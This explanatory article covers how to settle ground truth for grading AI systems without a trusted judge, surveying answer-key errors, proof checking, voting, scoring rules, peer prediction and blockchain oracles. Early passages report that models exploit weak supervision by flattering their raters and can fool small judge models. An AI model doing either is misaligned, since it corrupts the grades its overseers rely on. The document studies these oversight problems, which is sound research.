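# Settling ground truth for AI evaluation when no trusted judge exists

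## What is the problem when no trusted judge can say which answer is right?

In AI evaluation, ground truth is the answer that counts as correct. Grading requires a question, the system's answer, the ground truth and a way to tell whether the two answers match. This is trivial for a sum or a capital city, but for a long physics calculation, a legal opinion or a forecast, someone must first settle the ground truth. They usually do this by asking a trusted judge, meaning a person, institution or program that can decide the question and has no reason to misreport the answer. The problem arises when people dispute the answer and no available judge is both able and trusted to decide. For example, an expert may understand the question but work for the company whose product is being tested, while a disinterested volunteer may be unable to follow the argument.

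Training and testing AI systems both depend on grades. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, first learns to predict text. Developers then have a grader (any person or model that reports whether an answer is right) score its answers, and they adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the grader mistakes a wrong answer for a right one, training reinforces the wrong answer. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* offers a rule of thumb that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The first condition Wei lists is that everyone agrees what a good solution is. Testing mostly uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. Companies act on the scores, including, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, when they make deployment and safety decisions.

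Good supervision is often missing on difficult tasks. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) points to evidence that models exploit weak supervision, for instance by flattering the person who rates them. Using another language model as the judge does not remove the problem, because a judge much smaller than the deceptive model it grades can do worse than guessing.

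Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks their overseers cannot check directly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions. Amodei and colleagues were concerned in 2016 with a shortage of human attention, while Bowman and colleagues were concerned in 2022 with systems that might outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. LessWrong's *Scalable Oversight*, a reference entry on a forum for AI safety research, lists proposals such as having groups of weaker AIs supervise a stronger one and having AIs debate each other. A debate may make a hard question easier to decide, but it still needs an honest judge.

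According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and their staff may struggle to verify that oversight. Yet *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading laboratory using published scalable oversight protocols in production.

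### Four kinds of contested answer

"Hard to grade" covers several quite different situations. Nardo (2026), in *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, likens the usual division of tasks into easy and hard to a division of birds into ravens and everything else. Four situations matter for settling ground truth, and votes and payments cannot serve the same purpose in all of them.

Sometimes a question has a definite answer, but checking it takes a lot of work. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. One problem is to calculate the Page time of a certain model black hole, a single number that marks a turning point in how the black hole gives up information. A physicist who had co-written the research behind the problem needed about a day to compute it, and the team estimates that other specialists would have needed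 several days before AI agents were available. A vote among physicists could in principle settle a question like this, but only if each voter had done enough of the work to have some evidence about the answer.

The answer to a forecasting question is unknown when the forecast is made but becomes clear later. For example, nobody knows in January whether a regulator will approve a new drug by June, but the answer will be on public record by July. If the grade can wait, evaluators can record the forecasts and score them against the outcome, without anyone having to judge the reasoning behind them. But developers who are training a model want grades immediately, and a vote taken in January can only provide a substitute for the outcome.

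Other disputes depend on how one reads the question. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a Yale-led audit of physics benchmarks, discusses a question about an object on a spring with friction. A critical amount of friction brings the object to rest fastest without overshooting, and the question is whether the object can return to its resting position "more quickly" with less friction than that. The answer in the key is "no", but OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol answered "yes". The model is right if returning means reaching the resting point for the first time, and the key is right if it means settling there without overshoot. The physics is not in dispute. A vote can establish which reading most people adopt, and a community can agree to treat that reading as binding, much as a court does with a contract. That would only settle what the words mean, and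 rewriting the question would usually be better.

Some questions may also have no right answer, only judgements. Physicists have a shared sense of which research problems are interesting, though it falls well short of a consensus, and Chandra and colleagues remark that current AI systems do not seem to have the same taste. A poll can show what physicists think of a given problem, and a well-designed payment might get them to answer sincerely, but neither can establish a right answer. A grade based on the poll measures agreement with the people polled.

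### Answer keys with mistakes in them

The usual remedy is to have experts write the answer key in advance, but this fails more often than one might expect. In *TheoPhysEval*, specialists supplied both the problems and the solutions. The team compared only final numerical answers, partly to avoid errors that a language model might introduce as judge. At first, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, appeared to have got several problems wrong. When the team went back to the specialists, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers matched all the corrected ones. Its final score was 49 out of 50. Two other problems left a convention unspecified, so the team widened the key to accept the conventions the models had chosen.

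This way of finding errors works only when the model and the key disagree, as they did here, because the mismatch prompts a second look. If the model's answer had matched an error in the key, nobody would have had a reason to look again.

The same limit applies to the audit by Ansari and colleagues. For Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions, they gave GPT-5.6 Sol up to five attempts at each of the 202 physics questions that need no image. It failed 98 according to the key. Physics doctoral students reviewed those 98 and found a defective question or key in 86, a grading mistake in 4, and a real error by the model in 8. At least 43% of the 202 questions were therefore faulty, and the true share may be higher because nobody audited the questions that the model passed. One key, for example, gives −√2 for a ratio that can never be negative (the correct value is 2 − √2).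 Removing the faulty questions raised the model's average score from 47% to 79%.

The reviewers also disagreed with each other. Across the four benchmarks the team audited this way, two reviewers examined 196 of the rejected answers and labeled 56 of them differently, so a third reviewer decided those cases. Most of these disputes were about whether to blame the question or the grading, but in 22 the reviewers disagreed about whether the model was wrong. All of them had seen a preliminary review written by an AI, which may explain some of their agreement on the other cases.

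Benchmark errors can raise a model's score as well as lower it. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 programming tasks, an AI-assisted review found 27.4% of the tasks broken and human engineers found 34.1%. Some of the automatic tests reject working code because it doesn't match details the task never mentioned. Others check so little that an incomplete repair passes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) traces wrong labels that later benchmarks copied from earlier ones, and that reached the training data of reward models, the programs that grade answers during training.

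These cases are all fairly easy because qualified people existed, they had no obvious reason to lie, and a close look resolved most of the errors.

### Where a program can check the steps

In mathematics, unlike most subjects, a computer program can check an answer that no person is able to judge. Lean is a language for writing proofs as code, and its kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows by fixed rules. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any referee could read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checking programs, some written by third parties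 and in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that people use several proof checkers in the hope that a bug in one will not recur in another. During 2026, AI models became very good at finding such bugs. In response, Breitner wrote a checker with a formal proof, relative to standard set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

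People still have to judge whether the code states the theorem they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b and c, and every n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. The statement is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero, because 0ⁿ + 0ⁿ = 0ⁿ. Misstatement was a small worry for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, but it is a larger worry elsewhere. OpenAI released 290 papers with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. The company Axiom has a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement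 depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully.

So even here a question of wording remains, but it is far smaller than the question of whether 17 million lines of reasoning are sound. Hardly any other contested question can be settled this way, because no formal language lets us derive that a drug is safe or that a company broke a contract.

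### What votes and payments can do

Without such a program, one can still combine the reports of several fallible graders. The simplest way is majority voting, and the classic argument for it is a theorem published by the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785. Suppose 11 graders answer a question with two possible answers, and each is right 70% of the time. The chance that exactly six are right is 462 × 0.7⁶ × 0.3⁵, or about 13%, where 462 is the number of ways to pick six graders out of 11. Adding the chances for seven through 11 gives a 92% chance that the majority is right. With three such graders the chance would be 78%, and with 101 the majority would almost never be wrong.

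Majority voting lowers accuracy just as strongly when each grader is more likely to be wrong than right. If a tempting wrong answer means each grader is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 11 graders is right about 25% of the time, and adding graders lowers that further.

Condorcet's result also assumes independence, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, learning that one grader erred doesn't change the probability that another did. If eleven graders all rely on the same textbook, their majority is right only as often as a single grader, which is 70% of the time instead of 92%. This is a clear concern with language models that learned from much the same text.

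Using graders also assumes that they report what they think. They may not if they have a financial stake in the verdict or didn't bother to look at the answers. Payment rules are meant to address this, and the theory behind them starts from the Nash equilibrium. This is a set of choices, one for each participant, in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. When everyone drives on the right, for example, no single driver does better by switching to the left. Everyone driving on the left is also an equilibrium, so proving that a pattern is stable does not show that people will end up in it.

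A rule is incentive compatible if each participant does best by reporting honestly when the others are honest, which makes honesty a Nash equilibrium. One example is an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, because no bidder can do better than to bid what the object is worth to them.

The corresponding tool for probabilities is a proper scoring rule, a payment that forecasters expect to be highest when they state their real probability. For example, if a forecaster announces a probability q of rain, the rule might pay 1 − (1 − q)² dollars if it rains and 1 − q² dollars if it does not. A forecaster who thinks rain is 70% likely then expects to earn 79 cents by announcing 0.7, 75 cents by hedging at 0.5, and 70 cents by claiming certainty. In general, a forecaster who believes p and announces q expects to earn (q − p)² dollars less than by announcing p. A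 rule that pays q dollars for rain and 1 − q dollars for a dry day is not proper, because it rewards exaggeration. Under that rule, the same forecaster expects 58 cents for announcing 0.7 and 70 cents for claiming certainty. Qiu and colleagues use the logarithmic rule, which is also proper and pays according to the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

Every rule of this type needs the outcome before it can score a report. We can learn whether it rained just by waiting, but somebody has to spend the day on the black-hole calculation to get its answer. If nobody trusted will do that, there is little except the other graders' reports to score a grader's report against.

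## Can graders be rewarded for honesty by comparing their answers?

Peer prediction refers to payment rules that score a grader's report by its statistical relation to other graders' reports, without using the true answer. The simplest version pays two graders when their answers match. In 2004, Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built a game that showed the same picture to two randomly paired players and rewarded them for typing the same label, a cheap way to label images for AI research. Lehmann (2024) calls such schemes "output agreement" in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment rules. Their weakness is that players do best by guessing what the other will type. Someone who recognizes an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species.

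Rewarding agreement can also hide bad news. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes an eBay buyer who has a bad experience with a seller whose record is excellent. The buyer still expects the next customer to be satisfied, so a reward for agreement encourages the buyer not to report the bad experience.

A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose graders face many questions, each with two possible answers, "common" and "rare". "Common" is right for 90% of the questions. Each grader's check of a question points to the right answer 80% of the time, and the graders' errors are independent.

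A check points to "rare" on 26% of questions: 8% where "rare" is right and 18% where "common" is right and the check is wrong. So a grader who has seen "rare" should still think "common" is right with probability 0.18/0.26, or about 69%. The chance that another grader saw "common" is then 0.69 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 0.2, or 0.615. If a match pays one dollar, the grader earns an average of 38 cents by honestly reporting "rare" and 62 cents by falsely reporting "common".

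Honesty here means reporting what the check showed, even though the grader would bet on the other answer. The overseer needs these raw observations. If everyone reports them, about 80% of graders will say "rare" when "rare" is right, so the overseer can identify the correct answer. If everyone reports their best guess, they will all say "common" every time. This is an uninformative equilibrium, a stable pattern in which graders earn their reward by reporting something unrelated to what they observed.

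### Paying more for unusual answers

One repair is to divide the payment for a match by how often graders usually give that answer. Honest graders report "common" 74% of the time and "rare" 26%, so a match on "common" now pays 1/0.74 dollars and a match on "rare" pays 1/0.26. After seeing "rare", a grader expects to earn 0.385/0.26, or $1.48, by being honest and 0.615/0.74, or $0.83, by lying. After seeing "common", a grader expects to earn $1.06 by being honest and $0.83 by lying. Honest graders earn $1.17 per question on average.

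The repair works because seeing an answer makes it more likely than usual that a peer saw it too. A grader who sees "rare" raises their estimate of the chance that a peer also saw "rare" from the usual 26% to 38%. Paying for simple matches fails because 38% is still below half.

The rule also gives graders a reason to do the work. A grader who doesn't check earns $1 on average, whichever answer they give, so checking adds 17 cents to their average pay. If checking takes $5 worth of time, the organizer can multiply every payment by 30, and an honest grader then earns about $35 per question. Miller and colleagues prove that a large enough multiple always covers a fixed cost of checking, provided the other graders are honest. They add that multiplying payments can also outweigh a conflict of interest, as long as the organizer knows how much the grader stands to gain.

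If the organizer has fixed the frequencies in advance, graders can still earn more by all agreeing to say "rare" every time. Every report then matches and pays 1/0.26, or $3.85, more than three times what they would earn by reporting honestly. No grader gains by switching to "common" alone, because that report would match no other.

The organizer can fix this problem by measuring the frequencies from the graders' reports on other questions. If everyone always says "rare", its measured frequency is 100%, and a match pays only $1, less than the $1.17 for honesty. Lehmann describes two trials of such rules, which researchers call peer truth serums. One was with students who graded each other's work, and the other was with online workers who answered questions about themselves. Data quality improved slightly in both trials.

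### Scoring a forecast of the other grader's report

Miller and colleagues took a different route in the work that gave peer prediction its name. The grader reports only an observation. The organizer uses it to compute the probability of each possible report from a second grader, and then applies a proper scoring rule to that forecast once the second report is in. With the logarithmic rule, the payment is

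ln P(second grader's report | first grader's report).

In the example, a report of "rare" becomes a forecast that the second grader will say "rare" with probability 0.385, and a report of "common" becomes a forecast that puts that probability at 0.216. A grader who saw "rare" believes the first forecast, so reporting honestly has a better expected score (−0.67) than reporting "common" (−0.74). The organizer can add a constant to every score to keep payments positive. The grader does not need to do this arithmetic, only to trust that the organizer does it properly.

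The method needs strong assumptions. The organizer must know how often each answer is right and how accurate the graders are, and the graders must agree with those figures. The graders must also have no other information about each other's opinions. Miller and colleagues give the example of an economist on a review panel who has a good idea of what the computer scientists will think of a proposal. The economist can raise their own expected payment by adjusting their report toward the computer scientists' view.

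Even when the assumptions hold, honesty is only one of several equilibria, and the others may give graders higher scores. If both graders always say "common", each scores −0.24, while honest graders average −0.56. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, cite a 2005 result by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings showing that no choice of payments avoids this problem with two graders, two answers and one question. In that case, any rule that asks only for observations and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, say the main obstacles to using peer prediction in practice are these other equilibria and the need to know the prior probabilities.

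Miller and colleagues suggest some defenses against collusion. With three or more graders, each payment can come out of another grader's account, so that the total is always zero and collusion cannot enrich the whole group. But then honest graders also gain nothing on average, while colluders avoid the work of checking. The organizer can also wait until the reports are in to choose which graders to compare, or call in an outside expert when the reports look suspicious, though that requires the trusted judge that is missing in this setting.

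### Asking graders what the others will say

In 2004, Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a way to manage without knowing the prior probabilities. The Bayesian Truth Serum asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. Someone who gives answer k earns

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ).

Here x̄ₖ is the share of people who gave answer k, ȳₖ is the geometric average of everyone's predictions of that share, and yⱼ is the person's own prediction for answer j. The first part rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second rewards accurate predictions, and the positive number α sets its weight.

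In the example, graders who saw "rare" predict that 38% of the others will report it, and graders who saw "common" predict 22%. If "rare" is right, 80% of a large honest crowd reports it and the average prediction is 34%, so answering "rare" earns ln(0.80/0.34), or 0.85. If "common" is right, 20% report "rare" and the average prediction is 24%, so answering "rare" loses 0.19. A grader who saw "rare" thinks there is a 31% chance that "rare" is right. For that grader, answering "rare" therefore earns 0.13 on average, and answering "common" loses 0.31.

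The organizer doesn't need prior probabilities, but the graders must share them. Lehmann notes that in public data sets people often start from very different beliefs. The original version also needs a large group of graders, though later variants work with two or three. Honesty is an equilibrium, but Lehmann cites work showing that dishonest equilibria can pay at least as much.

The same two questions can help the organizer combine answers. In 2017, Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed picking the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one whose actual share exceeds its predicted share. Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes, while those who know it is Harrisburg also know that the mistake is common. Suppose 65% say yes and predict that 90% of people will agree, while the other 35% predict that 70% will say yes. The average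 prediction for "yes" is then 83%, above the actual 65%, so "no" is surprisingly popular and the rule correctly picks it over the majority answer.

This can find the right answer when a tempting wrong answer misleads most graders, which is where majority voting does worst. It depends on the informed minority knowing that it is a minority. If the people who say "no" expected only 10% to say "yes", the average prediction for "yes" would be 62%, and the rule would pick the wrong answer. The rule is also only a way of counting responses, so it doesn't by itself make people answer honestly.

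### Comparing reports across many questions

Graders can't profit by colluding on a single answer if their pay accounts for how often they give each answer on other questions. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh built a mechanism on this idea in 2013. It pays two graders for agreeing on the same question and charges them for agreeing across different questions, where any agreement is due to habit. In the example, two honest graders agree on the same question 68.0% of the time. One grader's answer to question 5 matches the other's answer to question 9 with probability 0.74² + 0.26², or 61.5%. Honest graders therefore earn 0.065 on average, while graders who always give the same answer earn 1 − 1 = 0. Honesty is now the best-paid equilibrium. The mechanism only works for questions with two possible answers, and each grader must handle several questions of the same kind.

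Shnayder and colleagues extended this to any number of answers with a mechanism called correlated agreement, which counts two reports as agreeing if they occur together more often than chance would predict. If teachers grade essays from A to F, an A from one teacher and a B from another may count as agreement. Honest reporting then earns at least as high a reward as any other strategy, and a higher one than grading without reading the essays. But if A and B tend to occur with the same grades from other teachers, a teacher loses nothing by reporting A for a B essay, so the mechanism cannot enforce fine distinctions.

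Kong and Schoenebeck explain such rules in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one grader's report reveals about another's:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))].

The mutual information between two graders' reports is zero when the reports are unrelated, and it is a theorem of information theory that neither grader can raise it by garbling their own observations. Rewarding graders according to this quantity therefore makes honesty the equilibrium with the highest reward. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) applies this to hospitals that label medical images whose true diagnosis nobody knows, and Qiu and colleagues use a related mechanism to score language models. Measuring mutual information takes a lot of data because the amounts can be tiny. In the example, an honest pair shares only about 0.02 bits per question, whereas a full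 bit would mean that one grader's answer revealed the other's on a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely.

Yuqing Kong's determinant mechanism, published in 2020, needs far fewer questions. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, give the formula for two answers. The organizer splits the questions into two sets and, for each set, makes a two-by-two table of how often each pair of reports occurs. The payment is the product of the two tables' determinants:

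payment = det(M₁) × det(M₂).

The determinant of such a table is the product of the two agreement counts minus the product of the two disagreement counts. In the example, honest graders both say "common" on 58% of questions and both say "rare" on 10%, and each kind of disagreement accounts for 16%. With proportions in place of counts, the determinant is 0.58 × 0.10 − 0.16², or 0.0324.

Suppose one grader reports a fraction a of "common" observations as "rare" and a fraction b of "rare" observations as "common". This multiplies the expected determinant by 1 − a − b, and the expected payment by the square of that. The square is never larger than 1, so lying never raises the expected payment, however the other grader misreports. If the other grader never looks, the expected payment is zero whatever the first grader reports.

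The method needs at least four questions when each has two possible answers, and at least 20 when each has ten. These minimums are enough for the proof but leave the payments extremely noisy. With four questions, an honest pair in the example receives nothing 97% of the time, gains one unit 1.6% of the time and loses one 1.2% of the time. The average payment is never negative, but individual payments can be, contrary to what Chen and colleagues write.

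They also call honesty a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do. Lehmann warns against reading the term "dominant truthfulness" that way, since no rule that relies only on other people's reports can make honesty dominant in that sense. The two statements are compatible because the proof assumes that each grader misreports in the same way on every question. It doesn't cover graders who respond to some other feature of the question.

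### Swapped labels and shared shortcuts

Response length is one such feature. Suppose the graders are judging written responses, half of them long, and length is unrelated to which answer is right. Every grader reports "rare" for a long response and "common" for a short one. The table gives the average pay per question for this pattern and several others in the example.

| Payment rule | All honest | All say "common" | All say "rare" | All swap the labels | All go by length |
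|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dollar for a match | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Logarithmic score for the forecast | −0.56 | −0.24 | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.60 |
| Match divided by fixed frequency | 1.17 | 1.35 | 3.85 | 2.37 | 2.60 |
| Match divided by measured frequency | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 2.00 |
| Same-question minus cross-question agreement | 0.065 | 0 | 0 | 0.065 | 0.50 |

The last two rules keep graders from gaining by always giving the same answer, but they reward graders much more for judging by length than for judging honestly. Graders who judge by length always agree on the same question and agree only half the time across questions, which is the pattern the rules reward. Mutual information and the determinant have the same flaw. The theorems exclude this case by assuming independence, as Condorcet's theorem does. The graders don't have to conspire, because a reward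 that favors length could separately lead each of them to judge by length.

If all the graders swap the labels, reporting "rare" when they see "common" and "common" when they see "rare", they earn exactly what honest graders earn under the last two rules. Refining the payments can't prevent this, because the swapped reports have the same statistics as honest ones with the labels exchanged. If "common" and "rare" were equally likely to be right, the swapped reports would look just like honest ones. Telling them apart requires outside knowledge, such as which answer is usually right or the true answer to a few of the questions.

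Lehmann notes that if there is any chance, however small, that someone will check a grader's report against the truth and pay accordingly, honesty is the grader's best strategy whatever the other graders do.

A complete swap may seem unlikely, since everyone would have to make the same odd choice, and people already share meanings for words like "right" and "wrong". Most defenses of peer prediction, including that of Miller and colleagues, rely on graders being honest by default. Experiments are needed to show whether people settle on honesty when other patterns of answering pay more.

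### Experiments with people

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran the first controlled test. They told online workers a story about children who visit a house on Halloween. The house is equally likely to be one of two types. One type gives out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both give out gummy bears the rest of the time. Each child secretly receives one candy, and a clown pays the children based on what they all claim they got. The workers could not talk to each other, but they played repeated rounds with the same partners and saw summaries of earlier claims.

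In the first version, groups of three played 20 rounds. Honest play earned $0.91 on average, while claiming M&M's every time earned each player $1.50. The share of games in which all three players always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%, and only about 5% of the 103 games settled on honest play. When both candies paid the same, 36% of the games settled on gummy bears, the slightly more frequent candy.

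The team then tried to make honesty more attractive. In one version, players in groups of four earned $0.15 each if they all made the same claim every time and $0.50 each if they all played honestly. This stopped nearly all groups from coordinating on one candy, but no game settled on honesty. Another version removed the equilibria in which everyone makes the same claim, but it did no better, and more than half of its players used a strategy close to random. A final set of workers played alone for a flat $0.90 per round, and two thirds of them were truthful throughout.

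The result is a serious problem for the early mechanisms, because the payments made people less honest than they were with no incentive. But the setting favored the flat payment. The workers learned their candy without effort and had no reason to lie about it, whereas real graders have to work for their observations. The instructions also made clear that any claim was acceptable, and repeated rounds with the same partners made coordination easy. The experiment did not test the mechanisms that compare reports across questions.

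Studies of the truth serum have found the opposite. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (2012), Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec anonymously surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about dubious practices in their own research. Those given an incentive to tell the truth admitted to more of them, and the effect was larger for practices that respondents considered harder to defend.

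Lehmann describes a 2013 experiment by Ray Weaver and Prelec that, unusually, had a benchmark for the truth. People whose donations were real gave 44% of their earnings, while people asked hypothetically said they would give 77%. With the truth serum, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%. An earlier study, in which students voted on whether to donate, found a smaller effect. When the donation was real, 40% voted for it, compared with 81% when it was hypothetical. The truth serum lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%.

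It is doubtful how much of this the payment formula caused. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, point out that the psychologists were told only that the scoring rewarded truth-telling and came from a paper in the journal *Science*. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and observes that it would work just as well with no mechanism behind it, as long as people believed the claim. The claim may also be false, since honesty maximizes the payment only if others are honest too. One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments left out the claim and just showed people their scores after each answer. They said they recognized fewer invented names as the survey went on, which suggests that the formula has some effect of its own. In another group's experiment with dice and coins, adding such scores to the claim made little difference.

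Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend these mechanisms for practical use yet, mainly because most are too complicated to explain to the people they pay. Some field results are encouraging, though. In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) report that peer prediction on an online polling platform performed about as well as prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes.

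Baillon and colleagues designed a simple payment rule. Someone who answers "yes" earns the share of people who say yes minus the share expected beforehand, and someone who answers "no" earns the negative of that amount. In their first study, 210 people guessed which of two boxes of colored balls was in use. Before each guess, they could do a tedious counting task to see one ball drawn from the box in use. Compared with a flat fee, paying for correct answers raised the share of tasks in which people did the counting by 23 percentage points, and the peer payment raised it by 14 to 16 points. People who had seen a ball usually reported what it suggested under all three schemes. The peer payment therefore helped mainly by getting people to do the work needed to see a ball, whereas Gao and colleagues' workers never had to work for their information.

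The second study asked students in the United Kingdom in late 2020 whether they had recently been in situations that broke Covid-19 guidance, such as standing too close to someone in a queue. The peer payment raised the share who admitted to at least one such occasion by about 10 percentage points in the first week and 8 or 9 in the second. The share who admitted to at least two did not clearly increase. Baillon and colleagues interpret the higher rates as a sign of honesty, because people tend to under-report behavior that others disapprove of. But the rule paid for "yes" whenever admissions rose above the previous week's level, so students who expected a rise had the same reason to say yes whether or not it was true.

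## How does a vote that pays the majority try to find the truth?

Schelling-point voting pays voters who side with the majority, in the hope that the truth is the answer everyone expects the others to give. It extends the reward for matching answers from two graders to a whole crowd, and its main use is on blockchains. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain with nobody in charge. Some blockchains run contracts, programs that hold money and pay it out when a condition is met. A contract can check a calculation, but it has no access to outside facts, such as who won an election, so it needs an oracle, a system that reports them. If one person supplied the facts, everyone would have to trust that person.

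### Focal points and SchellingCoin

The economist Thomas Schelling studied games in which players win by making the same choice without communicating. *Guessing Is Not Judging* (Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel, 2026) gives the example of two people who will receive $1,000 if they meet somewhere in New York tomorrow but can't arrange a time or place. Many people would go to Times Square at noon, because that choice stands out and each person can expect the other to notice. Schelling called such choices focal points. Splitting the difference in a price negotiation can also be a focal point.

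In *SchellingCoin* (2014), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed using focal points to report facts. He imagined two prisoners in separate rooms who are given the same list of eight numbers and go free only if they pick the same one. Picking at random would give them a one in eight chance. People do much better in practice, because most choose 100000 from a list that otherwise contains numbers like 14237 and 59049.

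In SchellingCoin, participants report a fact such as the price of Ethereum's currency in dollars. Each first submits a hash of their answer combined with their address. A hash is easy to compute from the answer but hard to reverse. Participants then reveal their answers, and the program checks them against the hashes. It sorts the valid answers by size and rewards everyone between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Buterin argued that the truth is "arguably the most powerful Schelling point out there". He compared the method to questioning suspects separately, because they can easily agree by telling the truth but have to plan ahead to tell the same lie.

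A year later, Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, set out the payoffs for a question with two possible answers, where P is the reward for matching the majority:

| | You vote "yes" | You vote "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote "yes" | P | 0 |
| Most others vote "no" | 0 | P |

Suppose each voter in the majority receives a payment P. A voter who thinks the majority will say "yes" with probability q expects to earn qP by voting "yes" and (1 − q)P by voting "no", so "yes" pays more whenever q is above one half. The payment doesn't depend on the true answer. Everyone voting for the truth is a Nash equilibrium, but so is everyone voting for the same falsehood. The truth affects votes only because voters who have seen the evidence expect others to have seen it too.

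*Accord* (2026), a design for arbitration on the Solana blockchain, describes a version with penalties. A voter with h tokens gains δh for siding with the majority and loses δh otherwise, where δ is a fixed rate. If q is the probability that the majority votes "yes", then voting "yes" earns δh(2q − 1) on average, so the voter's choice still depends on whether q is above one half. According to *Accord*, voters who reason about each other's votes will settle on the truth when the question is objective. Whether they do depends on how good their evidence is.

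### When the right answer is unpopular

Paying graders to vote with the majority has the same weakness as paying two graders to match. In the previous section's example, where "common" is right for 90% of the questions and checks are 80% accurate, a grader whose check comes out "rare" earns 0.69P on average by voting "common" and 0.31P by voting "rare". So every grader votes "common" every time, even though honest votes would almost always give the right verdict.

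Unlike many peer prediction rules, a majority vote doesn't correct for how popular an answer is, so voters' evidence has to be strong enough to outweigh an answer's unpopularity. In the example, voting "rare" after seeing "rare" pays better only if checks are right more than 90% of the time. With 95% accuracy, it earns 0.68P. A surprising football result is therefore no problem, because anyone can look up the score, but a surprising correct answer to a hard technical question could easily lose.

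Paul Sztorc's Truthcoin, another early design, analyzes many votes together. In *The Oracle Problem*, Sztorc (2017) explains why one reporter is not enough. If Arthur and Beatrix bet on Brexit and let Charles settle any dispute, the loser can offer Charles up to the value of the bet to lie. Sztorc's white paper, *Truthcoin Peer-to-Peer Oracle System and Prediction Marketplace* (2015), instead proposes an "oracle corporation" of anonymous users who decide the outcomes. They vote with its shares, which are tradeable tokens. Singular value decomposition, a statistical technique, is used to find the main pattern in the votes and measure how well each voter fits it. Votes count for more if the voter agrees with the others now and has done so in the past.

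Truthcoin's project description claims that, in theory, unanimous honesty is the only Nash equilibrium. But measuring conformity can't establish this, because voters who all swapped "yes" and "no" would agree with each other just as much. Truthcoin therefore also depends on honesty being the obvious choice for voters to coordinate on, and Sztorc limits it to widely known information.

### UMA

UMA is an optimistic oracle, meaning that it accepts a proposed answer unless someone posts money to dispute it. Its best-known user is the prediction market Polymarket. According to Polymarket, a proposer posts a bond, typically $750, along with an answer. The proposer earns a reward if the answer stands and loses the bond if it is wrong or premature. Others have two hours to object by posting an equal bond. The bonds discourage careless proposals and frivolous objections. According to UMA's *FAQs*,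 a successful objector receives half of the proposer's bond, which gives people a reason to look for mistakes. The first objection only leads to a second proposal, so it takes two objections to trigger a vote.

Originally, anyone could propose an answer. Since September 2025, Polymarket has been able to restrict proposals on chosen markets to people with a record of accuracy. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month.

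If a question goes to a vote, people first have 24 to 48 hours to submit evidence and argue in UMA's online channels. Voters must stake UMA tokens, which means depositing them and putting them at risk, and their votes count in proportion to their stakes. They submit votes for 24 hours, hashed to keep them secret, and reveal them over the next 24, so nobody can wait to see which side is ahead and copy it.

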